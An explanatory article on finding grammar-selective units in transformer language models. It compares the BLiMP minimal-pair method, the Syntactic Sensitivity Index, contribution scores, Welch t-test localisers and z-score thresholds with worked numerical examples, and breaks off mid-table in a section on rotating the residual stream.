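# Grammar-selective neurons in transformer language models: how correlation scores find them and what they can show

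## What does it mean for a neuron to be selective for grammar?

A grammar-selective neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity depends on one grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement, more strongly or more consistently than on other rules. Researchers look for such units by feeding the model pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical respect. They record every unit's activity on each sentence and rank the units by how consistently their activity differs within the pairs. Language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well, at least for the more common rules of English. Searching for selective units is one way to investigate whether particular parts of a model are responsible for this ability and, if so, which ones.

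### The units inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates at each position how likely each possible token is to come next. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feedforward part.

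In GPT-type models, attention uses the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feedforward layer processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at that position, which is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this stream as the only channel through which the components pass information across layers and positions. So in "The author laughs", a feedforward neuron at the position of "laughs" can register that the subject is singular only if attention has already carried that information over from "author".

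For the multilingual model BLOOM, Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, write the feedforward layer as

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the layer's input vector and y is the vector it adds to the residual stream. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Each entry of h is one feedforward neuron. To compute its value, the layer multiplies each coordinate of x by the matching weight in one row of W₁, sums the products, adds a constant and applies σ. That value sets how much of one column of W₂ enters the residual stream. A neuron therefore has an input pattern, which determines when it is active, and an output vector, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. Llama and many other recent models use a gated variant, in which the layer computes two weighted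 sums of x for each neuron, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other.

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still use it because it is easy to study. In Hugging Face's default configuration, it has 12 layers and 768 coordinates in the residual stream. Modular's programming tutorial *Step 01* explains that the feedforward layer is four times as wide by default, which makes 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in the whole model. Counting the residual stream once after each block adds another 9,216 coordinates.

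The literature uses the word "neuron" loosely. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation, and studies of grammar differ in what they score. Zeng and colleagues use the entries of h. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, use the coordinates of the residual stream after each block. The word "unit" covers both. The choice matters because σ acts on each feedforward neuron separately, while no comparable operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. Even the effects of a feedforward neuron are hard to isolate, because its output is added to the outputs of all the others. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) names this addition as a complication in tracing later behaviour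 back to individual neurons.

### Minimal pairs and the BLiMP benchmark

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, usually so that one is grammatical and the other is not:

- The author laughs.
- \*The author laugh.

In a minimal pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other, which linguists mark with an asterisk, is not. The two sentences have the same topic and length and share nearly all their words, so these shared features cannot explain a difference in how the model processes them.

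The usual source of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BLiMP*. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs each, in 12 categories. Warstadt and colleagues call the sets "paradigms" and the categories "phenomena", but Kryvosheieva and colleagues call each of the 67 sets a phenomenon, and that is the more convenient usage for work on units. Half of the categories look like this:

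| Category | Sets | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | A present-tense verb matches its subject in number |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | "This" and "that" go with singular nouns |
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | A reflexive pronoun matches the noun it refers to |
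| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | "Ever" needs a negation or a similar context |
| Filler–gap dependencies | 7 | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | A missing object needs a word such as "what" to stand for it |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | Some phrases do not allow a part of them to move away |

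Warstadt and colleagues used a script to generate the sentences. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and the script filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, each labeled with the grammatical and semantic features needed to keep sentences well formed. To check the sentence pairs, twenty people judged five from every set. Their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual judges matched it 88.6% of the time.

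Scoring a model on BLiMP needs no extra training. The model assigns each sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. It gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability, and its score is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing gives 50%. For "The author laughs" and "\*The author laugh", if each word is one token, the probabilities of "The" and "author" are the same in both sentences, so the result depends only on whether "laughs" or "laugh" is more probable after "The author".

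In longer sentences, the words after the critical one also affect the sentence's probability. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous", which a model might prefer to "The cats is numerous" only because "numerous" is much more likely after "are". They compared scoring whole sentences with methods that stop at the critical word and got broadly similar results, though not for every set. Token counts can also distort the comparison, because each additional token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one. For that reason, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) keeps only pairs whose two sentences have the same number of tokens.

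The best model in the original tests, GPT-2 large, scored 81.5% overall, while individual people scored 88.6%. Later models have closed much of that gap. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers and found that the best model matched or beat human judges in 7 of the 11 BLiMP categories compared. Median accuracy across models was above 85% in every agreement category but below 75% for island effects, negative polarity items and several others that involve meaning as well as form. A model that gets most pairs right has a grammatical ability that researchers can try to locate in its units, but if it is often wrong, a unit that separates the two sentences may have little to do with any such ability.

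*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. The implausibility does limited harm since, as Warstadt and colleagues argue, both sentences of a pair are equally odd. The lack of variety is a bigger problem, and it matters more for scoring units than for evaluating models. A unit that behaves the same way on all 1,000 pairs of a set may be following the grammatical rule or just one sentence pattern that the script filled in 1,000 times.

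### From a sentence to one number per unit

A unit has a separate activation at every token, so a three-token sentence gives three activations per unit. To compare sentences, researchers reduce these to one number. Some, including Zeng and colleagues, average the activations over all tokens. Others, including Kryvosheieva and colleagues, use only the activation at the last token. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, a workshop paper that also uses BLiMP, does the same.

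The two reductions, taking the last token's activation and averaging over all tokens, can give quite different results. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.1 on "The", 0.4 on "author" and 0.9 on "laughs" in the grammatical sentence, but 0.3 on "laugh" in the ungrammatical one. The first two activations are the same in both sentences because a GPT-type model computes them before the sentences diverge. The response difference, meaning the activation on the grammatical sentence minus the activation on the ungrammatical one, is 0.6 at the last token but 0.2 when averaged over the three tokens. With nine shared words before the verb, the average would shrink to 0.06, even though the neuron's activations at the verb had not changed.

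A unit's value at the last token shows only what is left of the contrast at the end of the sentence. In "These casseroles disgust Kayla." the last token is the full stop, as it is in the ungrammatical version. A unit can differ there only if attention has carried information forward from the verb or from the words after it. A unit that responds strongly to the wrong verb but stops responding before the full stop will be missed.

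A set of 1,000 sentence pairs gives each unit 1,000 values for grammatical sentences and 1,000 for ungrammatical ones. A correlation score or another statistic then reduces these to a single number that measures how consistently the unit's values differ between the two groups.

### Responding, responding selectively, and mattering

The approach comes from brain imaging, where researchers use a "localiser" to find the regions of an individual's brain that support a mental process. In the standard localiser for language, which Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, people read sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words in the scanner, and researchers pick the spots that respond most strongly to the sentences relative to the non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*,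 applied the procedure to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues narrowed it from language in general to single grammatical rules by replacing the sentences and non-words with the two halves of BLiMP's minimal pairs.

A localiser produces a list of units, and it is easy to read too much into that list. Saying that a model has "a neuron for subject–verb agreement" can mean any of three things, each of which calls for different evidence: that the neuron responds to agreement, that it responds only to agreement, or that the model relies on it to get agreement right.

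A unit responds to a phenomenon if its activation differs consistently between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, including in pairs not used to select it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this by splitting each BLiMP set in half and independently picking the top 1% of units from each half. Averaged over seven models, the overlap between the two selections ranged from 63% to 95% across the 67 sets, compared with 1% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the response is stable, though both halves come from the same templates.

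A unit that responds to one grammatical phenomenon may also respond to many other things. Selectivity is how much more strongly or consistently it responds to that phenomenon than to others, so measuring it requires the unit's scores on those others as a background distribution. Brain researchers make a similar comparison; Tuckute and colleagues also gave their participants a spatial memory task to see whether the language regions responded to it. The comparison is clearly necessary in language models. One unit in the Gemma model was among the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, so it could have seemed selective to anyone who looked at only one of those 52. Even scores on all 67 English phenomena don't show how the unit responds to French or computer code.

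Neither kind of evidence shows whether the model relies on the neuron. A neuron can track agreement accurately even if later layers don't use its output. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret brain activity, as in the imaging study *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*.

Researchers can test what a unit contributes to a language model through ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measuring how the model's performance changes. Using zero is cruder. If the activation is normally far from zero, later layers receive a value that rarely or never occurs otherwise, and the damage may reflect that unusual value more than any loss of information. Using the average removes only the variation between inputs. Either result means little without a comparison, such as ablating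 random units. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon to zero, accuracy on that phenomenon fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for the same number of random units.

A localiser does not always pass this test. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used one to select units for mathematics and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. Ablating the selected units did not do significantly more harm than ablating the controls, and on one mathematics benchmark the units with the lowest activation mattered more. The tasks were not grammatical, so the result does not contradict the findings on agreement, but it shows that a strong response does not guarantee that a unit is important.

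Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the one the same unit had on a different input. The researcher then checks whether the output changes accordingly. For example, one could run a model on "The author" and on "The authors", copy one unit's value at the noun from the plural run into the singular one, and see whether the prediction shifts from "laughs" towards "laugh". If it does, the unit carries information about number that the model uses to choose the verb. This is a more specific finding than a general drop in accuracy after removing the unit's activation. Graichen and colleagues found interventions of any kind in only 19% of studies.

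## How does a correlation score pick out a neuron?

A correlation score measures whether a unit responds in the same way to many minimal pairs that test the same grammatical rule. In *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) count a unit as selective only if its score on one grammatical phenomenon is unusually high compared with its scores on others. They give an exact formula for the score of a whole layer, but they describe its extension to single neurons only in words, and different readings of those words would select very different units.

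### The Syntactic Sensitivity Index

Duan and colleagues call the layer version the Syntactic Sensitivity Index, or SSI. To compute it, they average a layer's activations over all the tokens of a sentence to get one vector per sentence, and divide that vector by its length. They then subtract the ungrammatical sentence's vector from the grammatical sentence's. The result, Δh, contains one response difference for each unit in the layer.

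Dividing each activation vector by its length stops sentences with large activations from dominating, but it also makes each unit's value depend on the other units in the layer. Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations of 3 and 4 on the grammatical sentence and 3 and 0 on the ungrammatical one. The first unit's activation is the same for both sentences, but the vectors have lengths 5 and 3, so its values after division are 0.6 and 1, and its response difference is −0.4. The effect is usually much smaller in a layer with hundreds of units, but a unit's response difference can still partly reflect changes in other units.

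The index compares the directions of the difference vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For one phenomenon in one layer, the definition is:

Intra = average cosine similarity between the difference vectors of two pairs from this phenomenon

Inter = average cosine similarity between a difference vector from this phenomenon and one from any other phenomenon

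SSI = Intra − Inter

Suppose two pairs for subject–verb agreement give the difference vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two pairs for another phenomenon give (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The four similarities between an agreement vector and a vector for the other phenomenon are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.54. The index for agreement is therefore 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.26. With real data, the averages cover many more combinations, since 1,000 pairs can be combined two at a time in 499,500 ways.

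Despite its name, the index measures how distinctive a layer's response is, so a layer can be very sensitive to grammar and still score close to zero. If a layer's activations shifted in one fixed direction whenever a sentence was ungrammatical, whatever the error, the layer would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences perfectly, but Intra and Inter would both be close to 1 and would cancel. The index also ignores the size of the shift, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a pair that barely changes the layer's activations counts as much as one that changes them greatly.

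The idea of comparing difference vectors is slightly older. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the later paper, used the similarity between activation differences to measure how similarly a model represents minimal pairs. The SSI reduces these similarities to one number per phenomenon and layer.

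To check whether the index is meaningful, Duan and colleagues compared models at many stages of training with their final versions. In both GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, the further a model's index was from its final value, the further its accuracy on minimal pairs tended to be from its own final value. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because nearly any property that changes during training moves closer to its final value over time, so two such properties will often appear related.

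### What the neuron version leaves open

Duan and colleagues compute two numbers for each neuron. They describe the first as the "average Pearson correlation of neuron *d*'s response across all minimal pairs" within a phenomenon. The second is a z-score, which measures how far that correlation is above the same neuron's correlations on other phenomena. They select a neuron if its correlation is in the top 25% and its z-score is above 2.

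The "average Pearson correlation" cannot be computed for a single neuron. A Pearson correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Each list needs at least two values, and the values have to vary. In a whole layer, each minimal pair gives a list of several hundred response differences, so one can correlate the lists from two pairs. A single neuron has only one response difference per pair. If it is 2 for one pair and 1 for another, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Keeping the neuron's activation at every token would supply a list, but the method averages over tokens before taking the difference.

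Duan and colleagues promised to release their code, which would show how they computed the score, once a venue had accepted the paper. No public repository appears to exist as of December 2026, so anyone who wants to use or assess the method has to work out what the score probably was. The best clue is that the paper cites work on multilingual models by Zeng and colleagues for its selection rule. Zeng and colleagues printed their formula and released their code.

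### The contribution score

Zeng and colleagues wanted to know which neurons are characteristic of a language, such as French or Hindi. They ran 100 Bible verses in several languages through BLOOM, collected the activations of all feedforward neurons for each verse in one long vector, and scaled that vector to length one. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is a sum with one term per neuron, namely the neuron's value on one verse times its value on the other. This makes it possible to break down the similarity between verses in the same language into the contributions of individual neurons. The contribution score of a neuron is

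sum of xᵢxⱼ over all combinations of two different samples i and j

where xᵢ is the neuron's value on sample i.

The same breakdown works for the SSI. Scaling each difference vector to length one makes Intra a sum of such contributions, one from each unit in the layer. A natural neuron version of the index is therefore the contribution score computed on response differences instead of activations. This version would explain the citation and fit the claim that the neuron analysis extends the layer analysis. Kryvosheieva and colleagues summarise the index as a comparison "based on activation magnitude", which also suits a sum of products better than a Pearson correlation, since a correlation ignores magnitude. The main objection to this reading is that the contribution score is not a Pearson correlation.

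A little algebra shows what the score measures. Let a neuron have response differences x₁, …, xₙ on n minimal pairs, with mean m and sample variance s² (the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by n − 1). The sum of all products xᵢxⱼ, including each value times itself, is the square of the total:

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² = n²m²

The products of values with themselves add up to

x₁² + … + xₙ² = (n − 1)s² + nm²

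Subtracting these leaves the products of different pairs. There are n(n − 1) of them if one counts both orders, so their average is

A = [n²m² − nm² − (n − 1)s²] / [n(n − 1)] = m² − s²/n

Statisticians test whether a mean differs from zero with the t-statistic, t = m / (s/√n), which divides the mean by its standard error. Substituting m² = t²s²/n gives

A = (s²/n)(t² − 1)

The average product, like t, is therefore large when the mean response difference is large compared with the variation between pairs.

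A neuron with response differences of 2, 1, 3 and 2 on four pairs has a mean difference of 2 and a variance of 2/3, so A = 4 − 1/6 = 3.83. Multiplying each difference by each of the others gives the same result, since the six products are 2, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 6, which average 23/6. A second neuron has response differences of 6, −4, 5 and −3. Most of these are larger in size than any of the first neuron's, but their signs alternate. The mean is 1 and the variance is 27.33, so A = 1 − 6.83 = −5.83. The first neuron correctly scores higher because its response is steadier, even though it is smaller.

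The score leaves out the product of each value with itself. These products are never negative, so including them would raise every neuron's score simply because its values vary. Without them, a neuron with no real response has an expected score of zero. A positive score is still weak evidence, because it only requires t to be above 1 or below −1, which happens in roughly a third of cases for a neuron with no real response.

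### Where the contribution score departs from a t-test

The score A doesn't depend on the direction of a neuron's response. A neuron with response differences of −2, −1, −3 and −2, which is more active on the ungrammatical sentences, also scores 3.83. This is reasonable for finding any neuron that tracks the rule, but one can't tell from the score alone which kind of sentence makes the neuron more active.

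A also depends on scale. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 10 leaves t unchanged but multiplies A by 100, so ranking neurons by A and keeping the top 25% favors those with large activations. Zeng and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in which some neurons are always active and therefore contribute a lot to the similarity of every language. They addressed it with the z-score, which compares each neuron only with itself.

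A less obvious departure comes from the number of pairs. The penalty for inconsistency is s²/n, which shrinks as n grows. With four pairs it can decide which neuron ranks higher, but with the 1,000 pairs of a BLiMP set it nearly vanishes, and A is almost the same as the squared mean. Suppose a neuron has a response difference of 20 on 50 of the pairs, perhaps those with one particular verb, and 0 on the other 950. Its mean is 1, its variance is about 19, and its score is 1 − 0.019, or about 0.98. Another neuron with a response difference of 0.9 on every pair scores only 0.81, so it ranks below the first neuron even though the first shows no difference on 95% of the pairs.

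So if Duan and colleagues used this score, their method measured average response more than consistency. Researchers who want to measure consistency could rank neurons by t, or divide A by the average squared response difference to make it much less dependent on scale. They could also apply the SSI's cosine similarity to a single coordinate. The cosine of two one-number vectors is 1 if the numbers have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs, so the average measures how often the signs agree. It is 1 for the neuron with differences of 2, 1, 3 and 2, and −1/3 for the one with alternating signs. This version measures consistency but does not distinguish strong responses from tiny ones.

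### Correlating the two halves of the pairs

One can compute a Pearson correlation for a single neuron by correlating its activations on the grammatical sentences with its activations on the matching ungrammatical ones. This fits the phrase "Pearson correlation", but it gives only one correlation per phenomenon, so there is nothing to average.

The correlation between a neuron's activations on grammatical sentences and on their ungrammatical partners is a poor measure of its sensitivity to grammar. Suppose a neuron has activations of 6, 7, 8 and 9 on four grammatical sentences and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on their ungrammatical partners. It separates every pair by 5, but the correlation is exactly 1, because calculating a correlation subtracts each list's mean and so removes any constant difference between the lists. A neuron that ignores grammar, with activations of 6, 7, 8 and 9 on both sets of sentences,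 also has a correlation of 1.

Reversing the score, so that a low correlation counts as a sign of sensitivity, doesn't fix the problem. Both of these neurons would then score zero. The highest scores would go to neurons whose two lists move in opposite directions, which often means that the response difference changes from one pair to the next. Minimal pairs make the problem worse, because any neuron that responds to particular words will have similar activations on both sentences, and so a high correlation, whether or not it is sensitive to the rule.

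The workshop paper *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* proposes a related method, a "separability score" that measures how reliably a neuron distinguishes the acceptable from the unacceptable sentence. Its abstract describes a "correlation-based metric" computed from "paired activation vectors", but doesn't give the formula. If the metric is the correlation between the paired lists, it ignores any constant difference between them, so a neuron whose activation is exactly 5 higher for the acceptable sentence in every pair gets the same score as one whose activations don't differ within any pair.

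A different correlation would measure how well a neuron separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It compares the list of all eight activations with a list of labels, 1 for each grammatical sentence and 0 for each ungrammatical one. The correlation is 0.91 for the neuron that separates every pair by 5, and 0 for the neuron that does not respond to grammar. This correlation carries the same information as a t-test between two groups of sentences, so it ranks neurons in the same order. However, it does not use the pairing, and the first neuron falls 0.09 short of a perfect score only because of differences between pairs.

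### The Welch t-test localiser

Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoid the word "correlation" and use a t-test openly. They take each unit's activation at the last token, drop the minus sign if there is one, and compare the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as two independent groups. Their statistic is Welch's t, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

t = (mean of grammatical − mean of ungrammatical) / √(variance of grammatical/n + variance of ungrammatical/n)

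The method selects the 1% of units with the highest t-values. GPT2-XL has 48 layers with 1,600 residual-stream coordinates each, so this means selecting 768 of 76,800 units.

The table shows the scores for six invented units, each with four minimal pairs. "Average product" is the contribution score A, calculated from response differences without scaling. "Correlation" is the Pearson correlation between the grammatical and ungrammatical activations.

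| Unit | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Response differences | Average product | Correlation | Welch t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 1 | 5.48 |
| B | 5, 4, 7, 6 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 3.83 | 0.89 | 2.83 |
| C | 8, 2, 9, 3 | 2, 6, 4, 6 | 6, −4, 5, −3 | −5.83 | −0.84 | 0.50 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | −5, −5, −5, −5 | 25 | 1 | −5.48 |
| E | 2, 3, 2, 3 | −2, −3, −2, −3 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 24.67 | −1 | 0 |
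| F | 11, 21, 31, 41 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

The average product and Welch's t agree on units A, B and C. Both give higher scores to the units with a steady response than to the one whose response changes sign. They disagree on the other three units.

Unit D is as reliable as unit A but more active on the ungrammatical sentences, so its t is strongly negative and the localiser ranks it last. This ranking rule comes from brain imaging, where researchers want only the regions that respond more to sentences than to non-words. With minimal pairs, a unit that becomes active at an error may be just as informative, but the localiser will never select it.

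Unit E is positive on grammatical sentences and negative on ungrammatical ones, so its sign separates them perfectly. Taking absolute values makes the two groups identical, so t is 0. This can happen only where activations can be both positive and negative, as residual-stream coordinates can.

Unit F shows how ignoring the pairing can hide a consistent response. Its activation differs by 1 between the two sentences of every pair, but it also varies from 10 to 41 depending on the words in the sentence. A test on the differences within pairs removes that variation by subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's, whereas Welch's test treats it as noise. Even if the pattern repeated over 1,000 pairs, t would rise only to about 2, so the unit would probably stay out of the top 1%. The localiser can therefore miss weak but perfectly regular responses in units that also respond strongly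 to vocabulary. It selects units whose response is large compared with the ordinary variation between sentences, which is arguably useful for finding the units most devoted to a phenomenon.

The two approaches also differ in how they select units. The localiser takes the top 1%, so it selects the same number of units for every phenomenon, even one to which no unit responds. It also makes no comparison with other phenomena, which is why one unit in Gemma could be in the top 1% for 52 of BLiMP's 67 sets. Duan and colleagues include that comparison in the selection by using the z-score.

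### Comparing a unit with itself on other phenomena

A z-score is the distance between a value and the mean, measured in standard deviations. Zeng and colleagues calculate it for each neuron separately:

z = (score on this language − mean score over all languages) / standard deviation of the scores over all languages

For grammar, phenomena take the place of languages. A neuron's scores on all the phenomena form the background distribution, and z measures how far its score on one of them stands out. Each neuron is compared only with itself, so multiplying all its activations by 10 doesn't change z. This makes it possible to compare neurons with different activation scales, but z doesn't measure how strong a response is. A neuron that scores 0.001 on one phenomenon and 0 on all others gets the same z as one that scores 1,000 and 0. The rule that a neuron's correlation must also be in the top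 25% is presumably meant to exclude neurons with weak responses. Zeng and colleagues describe only the threshold on z.

Their formula includes the score under examination in the mean and the standard deviation. This puts a ceiling on z. Suppose there are N phenomena and the neuron's score on one of them exceeds the mean by D. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the other N − 1 deviations must add up to −D. Their squares are smallest in total when they are all equal, each being −D/(N − 1), and the variance is then

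[D² + D²/(N − 1)] / N = D²/(N − 1)

The standard deviation is therefore at least D/√(N − 1), so z can never exceed √(N − 1). The highest possible z is 2.83 for the nine languages that Zeng and colleagues compared, 3.46 for the 13 phenomena that Duan and colleagues count in BLiMP, and 8.12 for all 67 sets. With five phenomena or fewer, no neuron could have a z above 2, however selective it was.

The ceiling also limits how many phenomena a neuron can be selective for. If a neuron responds equally strongly to k of N phenomena and not at all to the rest, its z on each of the k is √((N − k)/k), which is above 2 only if k is less than a fifth of N. The limit also holds for unequal scores, because by Cantelli's inequality at most a fifth of any list of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean.

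In a comparison of 67 sets, a neuron that responds equally to several sets counts as selective for all of them if there are 13 or fewer, and for none if there are 14 or more. The Gemma unit that the t-test localiser selected for 52 sets could not pass the z threshold on all of them. With nine languages the limit is one, so no neuron can belong to the key regions of two languages. Zeng and colleagues report that each language has its own region, but the method would have kept the regions separate even if many neurons responded equally to two languages.

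It is uncertain whether any of this applies to the grammar neurons. Duan and colleagues write that the background comes "from other phenomena", which could mean that they left out the phenomenon being tested. In that case z has no upper limit. For example, a neuron might score 10 on two of nine phenomena and 0 on the other seven. With all nine in the background, its z on each of the two is 1.87 and it fails. Without the phenomenon being tested, the background is one 10 and seven zeros, so z is 2.65 and the neuron passes for both. The choice of background phenomena matters too, since including similar ones makes it harder for a neuron to pass.

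### How many units would pass by chance?

Because a model has thousands of units, many can pass a threshold of 2 by chance. If each unit's score on a phenomenon were a random draw from its own normally distributed background, about 2.3% of units would score more than two standard deviations above the mean. Duan and colleagues score 9,216 units in GPT-2, a number that matches the coordinates of the residual stream and not the feedforward neurons. About 210 of those units would pass by chance. They selected 467, or 2.2 times as many.

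Requiring a unit to also be in the top 25% lowers the number expected by chance, but it is hard to know by how much. If the two conditions were unrelated, only a quarter of the 210 units, or about 52, would meet both. They are surely related, because a high score on the phenomenon helps a unit meet each one. So the expected number is probably between 52 and 210, if the scores follow a normal distribution.

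The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful for the contribution score. The score depends on t², and squares of random numbers have a lopsided distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones. For units that respond to no phenomenon, t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when there are many pairs, so t² − 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2. With a large background, z then exceeds 2 when t² exceeds 1 + 2√2, or 3.83, so t must be above 1.96 or below −1.96. This has a probability of 5.0%, more than twice the figure for a normal distribution, so about 464 of 9,216 such units would pass.

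The near match with 467 is probably a coincidence. The calculation assumes that the method used the contribution score and that the background noise is similar for every phenomenon. It also assumes that no unit has any real response to grammar, which is unlikely because Kryvosheieva and colleagues found stable responses in other models, including a larger GPT-2. But the calculation does show that selecting 467 units is not by itself evidence of specialisation, since a model with no grammar-selective units could yield about as many.

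Both comparisons also assume that the 467 units were all selected for one phenomenon. If the count combined selections for several phenomena, chance would account for many more units. With 13 independent phenomena, roughly 2,400 units would pass z = 2 at least once by chance, even if the scores were normally distributed.

Selected neurons can matter even when there are few of them. Of the 491,520 neurons in the version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues selected 7,182 for Spanish, or 1.5%, which is below the 2.3% that a normal distribution would produce by chance. When they deactivated these neurons, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 17% for Spanish but by no more than 6% for any other language. Deactivating a random 10% of all neurons, almost seven times as many, raised it by only 10% for Spanish. Evidently the number of neurons above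 the threshold doesn't show how important they are, but deactivating them can test that.

Researchers could estimate the chance count from their own data instead of from theory. For each minimal pair, they would randomly keep or swap the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". Swapping them reverses the sign of every unit's response difference on that pair. They would then recompute all the scores and z-scores and count the units that pass. Repeating this many times would show how many units to expect to pass if none responded consistently to grammar. This estimate doesn't assume a normal distribution or equal noise.

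Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a related control for their localiser. They took only the grammatical sentences of each set, relabelled half of them as ungrammatical, and formed 500 false pairs. They then used each half of these pairs separately to select the top 1% of units. The two selections overlapped by 1.03% on average, close to the 1% expected by chance, whereas real minimal pairs gave overlaps of 63% or more. If the localiser simply favoured units with unusually large or variable activations, it would have selected many of the same units from both halves of the false pairs.

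## Are the scored units really feedforward neurons?

In several studies of grammar, the scored units are not feedforward neurons. Duan and colleagues define a neuron as "a scalar activation in the feedforward sub-layer", but in the same sentence equate it with "one of the dimensions in the model's hidden representation". Their reported unit totals fit only the second definition, which describes a coordinate of the residual stream. The difference matters because one could replace these coordinates with mixtures of one another without changing the model's output, but could not do the same with feedforward neurons.

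### What the unit counts show

In GPT-2, Pythia and BLOOM, each feedforward layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, so the two kinds of unit give very different totals:

| Model | Residual-stream coordinates | Feedforward neurons | Total in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 768 = 9,216 | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 | 9,216 (Duan and colleagues) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 × 2,560 = 81,920 | 32 × 10,240 = 327,680 | 817,920 (Duan and colleagues) |
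| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 | 30 × 16,384 = 491,520 | 491,520 (Zeng and colleagues) |

The total for Pythia-2.8B, 817,920, matches neither column and is probably a misprint of 81,920. Duan and colleagues selected 2,890 units on average and report this as 3.53% of the model. That is the correct percentage of 81,920, but 2,890 is only 0.35% of 817,920 and 0.88% of the 327,680 feedforward neurons.

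We can't tell from the totals exactly which vectors Duan and colleagues used, because in GPT-2 the feedforward layer's output y and the residual stream both have 768 coordinates. Their description of "sentence embeddings for each layer" suggests they used the residual stream. In either case, the units come after the matrix W₂ has mixed the feedforward neurons' activations together.

Zeng and colleagues do score feedforward neurons, and in LLaMA they take the values after gating. Kryvosheieva and colleagues score the residual stream. In an appendix, they repeat the search on the outputs of the attention and feedforward modules, but those values also come after the mixing.

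Ablating a feedforward neuron by setting it to zero removes what that neuron would have added to the residual stream in one layer, while setting a residual-stream coordinate to zero removes everything that the token's initial vector and all the layers so far have put in that coordinate.

### Rotating the residual stream

A basis is a set of axes for writing a vector as a list of numbers. The same vector has different numbers on different axes, just as a place on a map has different coordinates if someone turns the grid. A basis is privileged if the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions, which makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with them.

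Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates. The first is 5 if the subject is plural and −5 if it is singular. The second is 5 in a question and −5 in a statement. A feedforward neuron in the next layer has weights of 1 and 0 for these coordinates, so its weighted sum is 5 for plural subjects and −5 for singular ones.

Now suppose we rotate the stream by replacing each vector (a, b) with (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). To compensate, we rotate the neuron's weights the same way, from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). Earlier layers need a matching change, so one that added (5, 0) for a plural subject now adds (3, 4).

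| Sentence | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates | Neuron's weighted sum in both versions |
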